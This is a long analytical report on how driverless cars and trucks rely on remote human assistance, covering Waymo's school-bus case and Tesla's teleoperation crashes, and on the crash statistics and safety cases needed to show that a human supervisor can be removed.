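The drivers who would benefit most from automation may also be the worst at supervising it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, makes this point about a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver. Tesla's fine print requires her to watch the road. Automation could help her stay in her lane, but she might be slow to correct it when it fails.

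To judge the claim, researchers would need crash counts for the same models on the same kinds of road, in the same weather and with similar drivers. They would also need to know how often drivers prevented a crash by taking over, because the published rate measures the car and driver together. A low rate could mean that the software rarely errs or that drivers are good at catching its errors.

A randomised trial would avoid many of these problems. Tesla has given owners free months of FSD before, and it could offer the next one to a randomly chosen half of eligible owners. Researchers would count every major collision in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. Drivers' choice to use FSD on easy roads could no longer distort the result, and the count would include any crashes caused by drivers who had got out of practice.

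If each group had 500,000 cars and each car drove 1,000 miles in the month, the group without FSD would have about 250 major collisions at Tesla's rate for manual driving. If the other group used FSD for 30% of its miles, and FSD really did cut the rate to a third, that group would have about 200. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The trial should also run for several months, because drivers in their first weeks with the system are probably still watching it carefully.

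## Driverless cars and trucks: people who answer the vehicle's questions

A driverless car has nobody on board to catch its mistakes, so its automated driving system (ADS) has to detect when it needs help. It then sends a question to a remote assistance centre, where a person looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies.

Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven American companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was the largest operator, with over 3,000 robotaxis. Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro also develop driverless passenger vehicles, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. A remote specialist supports an Aurora truck much as a dispatcher supports a human driver, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano,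 2026).

### One request, step by step

Motional's letter gives an example from a busy pick-up area.

1. The car comes to unusual traffic controls that its software can't interpret with confidence, and it makes a safe stop.
2. It sends the remote centre a view of the scene and its own proposed plan, which might be to wait until the traffic clears.
3. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage.
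4. The ADS checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. If something is in the way, the car doesn't go.
5. If the agent can't solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

A Waymo car often keeps driving while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the automated driving system may request more context even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's software assigns each one to an agent certified for that type of request, and the agent then returns to a general pool.

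The ADS can also delay acting on a suggestion. In a video Waymo describes, an agent proposes a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

May Mobility's agents mostly approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. Zoox's agents can see what the automated driving system detects and what it plans to do next, so they can correct a misinterpretation before the vehicle acts on it.

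### Which decisions the person affects

Most of these answers affect the route or behaviour layer of planning, such as whether the car treats a road as closed. An agent who suggests a path also contributes to the motion layer, although the ADS still computes the exact line and speed. Remote staff at six of the seven companies do not normally act on the control layer, but Tesla's staff can, and they can also change the car's destination.

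A one-word answer can matter as much as a suggested path. If the agent answers no when asked whether a road is closed, that answer largely determines what the car does next, even though the agent hasn't chosen a manoeuvre. The agent's influence depends on what other evidence the ADS has. It may have plenty of evidence about a cyclist in its path but very little about what a hand-written sign means.

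### Seven companies compared

The table describes the companies' arrangements in early 2026. Some of the latency figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and on follow-up questions to the companies.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way latency | If help or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
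| Waymo | Advise; a 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car is in reserve | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Finds a place to pull over |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive directly at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Not described in its letter |
| Zoox | Advise | Several US centres | Worst case 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |
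| Aurora | Advise | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Advise, or approve the vehicle's proposals | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Not described in its letter |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Motional | Advise, or approve the vehicle's proposals | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Stops, or stays in a safe position |

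The latency figures are not strictly comparable, because some are medians or typical values and others are worst cases. The companies are also at different stages. Motional's cars, for instance, typically still had a human supervisor on board, who could act if the remote agent didn't.

### What a quarter of a second changes

Latency here means the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote agent, excluding the time the agent needs to look at the scene and decide. At 30 mph, a car covers about 2 m during Waymo's 150 ms delay to a US centre and about 3.4 m during the 250 ms delay to the Philippines. If the agent then takes five seconds to answer, the car covers another 67 m.

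Markey's office argues that even milliseconds of delay can matter when a vehicle needs guidance in a dangerous situation. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit on delay for remote assistance. Waymo replies that the ADS handles real-time collision avoidance alone, without requesting help.

Waymo has the better argument on this point, because an agent who needs several seconds to answer can't prevent a collision even from Michigan. But delay matters if the scene changes while the agent is looking at it. A lane that was empty in the video may contain a cyclist by the time the answer arrives, and the cyclist's safety then depends entirely on the ADS's own check.

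Trucks have less time to wait for an answer, because a truck at 65 mph covers about 290 m in ten seconds and can't safely stop in its lane on a freeway. Aurora says a specialist's failure to respond should never affect safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre without an answer.

Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of overseas staff. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other companies employ only people in the United States, nearly all with US licences. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a US team. A licence is fairly weak evidence that someone can interpret a video of a strange junction. Waymo records whether its agents answer correctly, so it could largely settle the argument by publishing the error rate for each centre.

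### When a remote person takes the controls

According to Tesla's letter, its remote operators can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. They may take direct control only as a last resort, for example to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for an employee or a first responder.

An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. Tesla's requirements for direct input also include a stationary start, a good connection and a vehicle in good working order.

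The limits make sense because remote driving, unlike advice, depends on a person reacting in time. If the video and the command take a combined 0.3 seconds to travel and the operator takes one second to react, a car going 10 mph moves 5.8 m before it starts to brake, and a car going 2 mph moves 1.2 m. Latency matters most for Tesla, but the company did not give Markey its figure.

Driving slowly limits the damage from a crash but doesn't prevent one. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025 the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, within Tesla's speed limit. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) reports that a third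 operator steered a Model Y into a tree stump, and that Tesla had not previously named a remote operator as the cause of a crash.

In the post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in recent crash reports and questions whether the company's system is really Level 4. The count alone doesn't settle this, because a person may move a Level 4 car once it has stopped safely. The system would not be Level 4 if the cars relied on operators to get them to safety.

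Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. The tool comes close to remote driving, since the person decides when the car moves and roughly where, but Waymo says it has never used remote driving.

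### Remote support in China

Remote driving is more prominent in parts of the Chinese industry. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, has presented it as a backup for its driverless cars since 2020. The operator sits in a mock cockpit with a steering wheel, pedals and screens, and can take over through a 5G connection when a car can't handle a situation. Baidu has said its operators complete more than 1,000 hours of remote driving without an accident.

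Pony.ai, another large Chinese operator, says its remote staff guide the car but leave the driving to the ADS, much as Waymo says of its own staff. So Chinese practice varies by company, even though national trial guidelines from 2023 call for remote safety staff for all driverless taxis.

Waymo told Markey that, unlike other US and Chinese companies, it has never used teleoperation. Waymo's description of its competitors fits Baidu better than Pony.ai, and it leaves out how often anyone uses the remote controls. A company whose operators drive a car once a month may rely on people less than one whose agents answer thousands of questions a day. Chinese companies appear to publish no more than American ones about how often people help their cars.

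### How much the vehicles rely on people

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles requested help and how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to disclose the frequency. Markey's office concludes that the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

Waymo treats the figures as trade secrets and argues that the raw number of requests would mislead people. Its automated driving system resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, and Waymo says requests per mile have fallen over time. It had only about 70 agents on duty at any moment, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so they couldn't have been watching all of its cars.

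Waymo is right that a request count alone is hard to interpret, since a cautious system may often request help with things it could manage, while an overconfident one may rarely request help. But this doesn't justify withholding the share of requests in which a person changed the plan, which Markey also asked for. The ADS presumably resolves the easier requests by itself, so people may be answering a small number of very important ones.

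The frequency of requests matters for safety because each answer an agent gives could be wrong. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that they sent one request every 20 miles, that the ADS resolved 90% of them itself, and that agents got one answer in 1,000 wrong. Agents would then answer 20,000 requests a week and make 20 mistakes. With one request every 200 miles, they would make two mistakes a week. Nobody outside the company knows which request rate is closer to the real one, or how many of the mistakes would be dangerous.

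Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Its software has probably improved at getting round obstacles, but these figures are shares, so they also don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

Waymo told Markey more about outside checks than its competitors did. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, reviewing the training and visiting one of the centres. The auditors confirmed that Waymo followed the AVSC's best practice and that its agents' work counted as remote assistance, not remote driving. This supports the claim that Waymo's agents don't drive the cars, but it doesn't show how often the agents are wrong or how well the cars would manage without them.

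### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. The clearest public test of this claim is a case that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. The NTSB examines accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the agency's preliminary account.

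Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus coming the other way on an undivided road. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. The Waymo car was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

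The ADS had behaved better than the human drivers around it until a person gave it the wrong answer, which it accepted. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt that the vehicles reject bad advice.

The failure probably has to do with the kind of advice the agent gave. An ADS can check a suggested path with its own sensors and wait if a bicycle is in the way. It has much more difficulty checking an answer that supplies a fact it could not determine confidently itself. The lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for collisions would have found no problem. The companies' assurance may therefore hold for most unsafe paths but fail when an agent misidentifies what the car's sensors have detected.

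Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. The agent worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the car had been standing still and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The agent may have had a poor view, since flashing lights can look dark in a single video frame and a passing car can block the camera, but the NTSB's account doesn't cover this.

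Remote agents see an unfamiliar street for only a few seconds, without knowing what happened before, which is nearly the opposite of the problem bored Level 2 drivers have. Waymo assesses its agents on the accuracy and speed of their answers. Timing them could encourage hasty answers, although Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining.

In a case like this, an agent who wrongly answers yes makes the car wait for no reason, but one who wrongly answers no may cause it to drive past a child who is crossing the road. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "no", or could keep the car stopped until its software determines with high confidence that the signals are off. The second agent would help less if both agents saw the same poor image, because they might well make the same mistake.

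### What investigators have found since

The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause. Its investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency has also looked into another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

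Waymo had tried to fix the problem before the January incident. It recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and told regulators it had finished updating them by mid-November. But most of the school-bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA therefore opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the fix and find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

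Waymo's record may well have improved since the spring, but citations aren't a complete count of violations, because someone has to notice and report each one. The query could also show whether other remote agents gave wrong answers. If they did, better recognition of school buses would solve only part of the problem. The software would also have to stop sending questions it could answer correctly itself, or be able to overrule a wrong answer.

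### Questions that the vehicle never sends

Remote assistance can't help if the ADS doesn't detect that it needs help. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after several incidents. In one, a car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* (Hogan, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It also recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and over junctions where people direct traffic.

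Most human drivers would slow down behind a police car with its lights on, even if they had never heard of a rolling roadblock. A remote agent could probably have given the right advice. But if the software had classified the lane as open with high confidence, it would not have triggered a request for advice.

Waymo's agents do not monitor its cars between requests, so they would be unlikely to notice such a mistake in time. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but aren't "in the loop" until the ADS requests help. Continuous monitoring would catch some of these mistakes, but it would require many more people and give them the tedious job of watching, which drivers of Level 2 cars do badly.

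### When pulling over causes the harm

If help doesn't come, a driverless vehicle is supposed to reach a safe stop by itself. A stopped car can still block other people. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) mentions that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked traffic during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025. Pulling over avoids that problem, but it can be far more dangerous than stopping in place if the software has misunderstood what just happened.

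On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and it stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, which added to her severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car therefore tried to move out of the lane, which would have been reasonable after a minor scrape. One of its cameras still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her.

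No remote agent gave the car bad advice. The pull-over lasted a few seconds, too short for anyone to have understood the scene and stopped the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed their software to keep them stationary after certain collisions.

The crash shows why a minimal risk condition depends on the information the ADS has. After a crash, other traffic may hit a car that stays in its lane, but moving the car may injure someone underneath or beside it. On a slow city street, staying still until a person has checked is usually safer. On a freeway the choice is harder, because a second crash could kill the passengers.

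Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, with or without confirmation from a remote operator. Its system alerts operators in about 100 ms, but they need time to work out where everyone is, and the cameras may not show what is under the car. The safety of pulling over therefore depends on how accurately the software assesses the crash.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car apparently didn't move aside until a person told it to. Waymo could require its cars to wait for such an instruction after a collision on streets where traffic is slow, though this would sometimes block a lane for a few minutes.

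## What it takes to show that a supervisor can be removed

A safety driver may have nothing to do for months and then prevent a death. A few weeks of smooth driving are therefore little evidence that the car no longer needs her, and the effect of removing her might not be apparent for years. Suppose a company removes the safety drivers from 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, and this causes one extra death per 100 million miles. An increase of that size would nearly double the American death rate per mile, but the company would expect only one extra death every 1,000 days.

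### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for how much a clean record proves. If events happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-rn}$$

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which its probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

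By the rule of three, a million miles without a fatal crash gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about three fatal crashes per million miles, which would be a terrible rate. The record is therefore consistent with either a very safe car or a very dangerous one.

The same formula gives the number of incident-free miles a company needs to show that its cars' incident rate is no higher than a given level. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied it to road deaths in their 2016 report "Driving to Safety". The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

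The latest full-year rate gives almost the same answer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the distance needed is about 272 million miles. As human drivers get safer, it takes more miles to prove that a machine is no worse. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the distance to about 303 million miles.

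Less severe outcomes can be assessed over far fewer miles because they happen more often. The first three rates in this table are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates. The last is the national rate of people killed, so it isn't strictly comparable.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
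| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

Waymo has driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, which is close to the last figure, but the rule applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 431 million miles. A researcher could exclude that crash because the Waymo didn't cause it, but would then have to exclude the same kind of crash from the human figures. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

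Matching the human average is also a modest target. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies a safety factor of two to a rate of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 844 million failure-free miles. Measuring a death rate takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need about 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%, because it would have to record nearly 100 deaths.

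### Why old miles may not count for a new car

The formula assumes a constant crash rate, but a company changes its software many times while the miles accumulate. A new release may fix old faults and introduce others. If the new release has driven five million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate is 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The record of earlier releases is some evidence that the new one is safe, but how much depends on what the engineers changed.

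Most of Waymo's research pools all the company's driverless miles, across versions of its system. Waymo's reasons are that recent driving makes up most of the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a fault in the newest version would be slow to show up in the pooled figures.

The same problem arises in new cities. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but it has driven much farther in some of these cities than in others. The rule of three gives these bounds for each city.

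| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence by itself. In Atlanta, the same perfect record can't rule out that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. It is reasonable to expect them to do well there because they have done well elsewhere, but that expectation depends on how similar the cities are.

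Driving conditions also vary within a city. In *Waymo research*, Awan (2026) contrasts a Tuesday-morning motorway commute with driving past downtown bars at 2 a.m. Waymo's main comparison adjusts for which parts of a city its cars use, but not for time of day. It covers only surface streets, and none of the cities gets much snow. The results therefore can't show how Waymo's cars perform on freeways, which they have had to stop using, or in a Denver winter.

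### Waymo's safety record

In its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo cited 127 million driverless miles and 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Its newest figures, through June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles and show 95% fewer such crashes. Waymo published these figures on its own website, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers. One of those papers, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and was based on 56.7 million miles.

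Waymo compares the crashes it has to report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes on similar streets in the same areas. It counts every crash in which something hit its car, regardless of fault, unless the car was properly parked. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

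The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study submitted to a journal. The researchers read several companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met that standard. The researchers then calculated a crash rate for Waymo, the only company that published enough mileage.

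| Study | Driverless miles | Fewer crashes than human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer with serious injury or death | 39% to 99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer that people would report to police | Roughly 59% to 75% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer with serious injury or death | Roughly 85% to 99% |
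| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer with any injury | Roughly 79% to 85% |

The rough intervals are calculated from the published crash counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, so errors in the human benchmark could make the true uncertainty larger. The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication, so the count could rise.

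Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, so Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to explain the benefit. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also shows that results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the San Francisco figure.

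### Objections to the comparison

Human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted people, often in old cars. Streetsblog SF objects that "safer than humans" is an unpleasantly low standard. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance data partly address the problem of old cars. In a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

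Robotaxis often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA and found that the car was empty in 52% of the driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes used to compare injury rates, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the driverless share to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

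This is a good reason to be careful with injury figures, although Jang measured injuries per crash, not per mile. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, whom an empty car can hurt as easily as a full one. Empty cars probably exaggerate the drop in injuries somewhat, but they can't account for most of it.

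Crash reports can make automated cars look better or worse than they are. Companies write the descriptions, and when Jang used an AI model to work out which vehicle had struck the other, the model tended to follow the company's framing. It identified only seven of the 26 cases in which the automated car struck the other vehicle. But operators often tow a car that can't restart its automated system, so counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash exaggerates the damage.

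The comparison leaves out harms that don't add to the crash count, such as when a robotaxi delays an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting a child. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

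All these results measure the car together with its remote support, because agents responded to requests from the cars during the same miles. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely. The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo could remove the safety driver while keeping the agents, but it doesn't show what would happen if Waymo removed the agents too.

The record also doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), IIHS wants NHTSA to make every operator disclose its mileage, and Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. Without mileage, researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that different fleets have, as Jang did, but not how often those fleets crash.

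### Arguing from a safety case

A company can't use a record of 272 million driverless miles to justify removing its first safety driver, because it can only build that record after drivers are removed. It needs some other reason to believe the car is ready. Developers usually present their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

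The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones that engineers can test. Aurora's main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with claims that the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. Interiano's letter describes one requirement, that a truck must stay safe if no remote specialist answers its request. Engineers could gather evidence for this by cutting the connection on a test track, repeating the test in simulation with heavy traffic, and checking that the truck pulls over each time.

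Waymo tests each new version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the surrounding operation. It has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations are among the few ways to study deaths before a fleet has caused any, but their results depend on how realistically the company models other road users.

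Engineers can update a safety case for a new release or city much faster than they can accumulate new mileage. They identify what has changed, decide which claims it affects and test those again. But the safety case covers only the hazards they have thought of. Cruise's cars were supposed to pull over after a crash, which presumably seemed safe to people who hadn't considered that a pedestrian might be under the car.

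The people who write a safety case may want it to succeed. In 2006, 14 people died when a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because those involved assumed it was already safe. Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access and time to look for missing hazards. US regulators plan performance standards for automated vehicles, but for now the company largely decides whether a supervisor can be removed.

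Once the cars are driving, their crashes per mile are a test of the safety case. If a fleet crashes more often than the safety case predicted, at least one of its claims must be wrong.

### Removing people in stages

Companies reduce the risk of a wrong decision by removing people gradually, starting with few cars and few passengers. Waymo repeats most of the process in each new city:

1. A safety driver, whom Waymo calls a specialist, sits behind the wheel.
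2. The car drives with nobody behind the wheel, and only employees ride in it.
3. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
4. Anyone can book a ride.

Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start the second stage in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. In Houston, it served more than 100,000 people from its waiting list between February and August before opening to everyone. The company also returns to the first stage for new vehicles. When it began driving the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put specialists behind the wheel, although its other cars had long driven without them.

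A safety driver prevents some of the crashes that engineers need to know about before they remove her, so they simulate what would have happened if she hadn't taken over. In 2020 Waymo reported 47 collisions and other contacts from about 6.1 million miles in Arizona, driven mostly with safety drivers aboard. Of these, 18 had actually happened and 29 came from simulations. If Waymo had counted only the 18, it would have greatly underestimated the risk of removing the driver.

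Safety drivers are also an imperfect baseline. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver who was not watching the road.

Tesla added an intermediate stage when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. An employee sat in the passenger seat, with no steering wheel or pedals but with some way to stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering rides with no employee on board, at first in a few cars while the rest of the fleet still carried one. InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) described Tesla in June as piloting a "truly driverless service". In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla launched its ride service with an employee in the driver's seat because it lacked a permit for driverless rides. The name "Robotaxi" has therefore covered three levels of supervision, and Tesla's crash figures mean little without the miles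 driven at each.

The operator of a small fleet can remove its monitors long before it has enough data to show that doing so was safe. If Tesla's empty cars drove a million miles in Austin without a serious-injury crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate of such crashes would still be three per million miles, about 18 times Waymo's estimate for human drivers there.

Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing its safety case. Within weeks, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat, citing prototype parts in the truck itself. Aurora agreed, but said the person was an observer, the truck didn't need one to be safe, and the software would still do all the driving.

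The request shows that an automated driving system can be ready when the vehicle isn't, or at least when the vehicle's manufacturer isn't satisfied. It also makes the miles driven with an observer harder to interpret, because the truck was still supervised if she would have intervened in an emergency, and she added little protection if she wouldn't have. Aurora planned to operate without observers from the second quarter of 2026, using trucks from another manufacturer, International. In the February letter, Interiano calls Aurora's fleet "driverless" and doesn't mention observers.

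Aurora had driven a little over 100,000 driverless miles by late 2025, too few to show whether a supervisor could be removed. Even with no serious crashes, that mileage would only put an upper bound of 30 per million miles on the serious crash rate, so the decision had to depend on the safety case.

### The false summit

Tesla and Waymo disagree about how to eliminate the need for a supervisor. Tesla sells a supervised system to ordinary drivers and expects to improve it until it no longer needs their supervision. Waymo designed its system for driverless use from the start. It calls a very good supervised system a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it and sees how much is left.

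When Waymo was still Google's self-driving project, it let employees commute with a freeway driving system that they were supposed to supervise. Cameras showed them using phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, falling asleep. The team concluded that people would trust the system long before it was reliable enough, and dropped the product.

A car that still needs a supervisor can seem nearly perfect to its owner. If it makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, the owner might see about one a year. Human drivers in the IIHS study had roughly one police-reported crash every 250,000 miles, and Waymo estimates that they are in a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. If every mistake caused a crash when no driver was there to prevent it, the car would have to make mistakes about 25 times less often to match the human rate of police-reported crashes, and 480 times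 less often to match the rate of serious-injury crashes. Many mistakes would end harmlessly, so the real gap is smaller.

Waymo's other argument is that a supervised car can hand a problem to its driver, while a driverless one needs backup equipment, a way to stop safely and people who can help remotely. Adding these later may require new hardware. In January 2025 Elon Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in some older cars before they could drive unsupervised.

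Tesla's approach has advantages. Its customers pay for the cars and drive far more miles than any robotaxi fleet, on many more kinds of road. The cars therefore encounter rare situations more often, and Tesla may learn about a mistake each time a driver takes over. The approach is also more like Waymo's than the slogans suggest, since Waymo used safety drivers for years and Tesla now runs a separate robotaxi service with remote staff.

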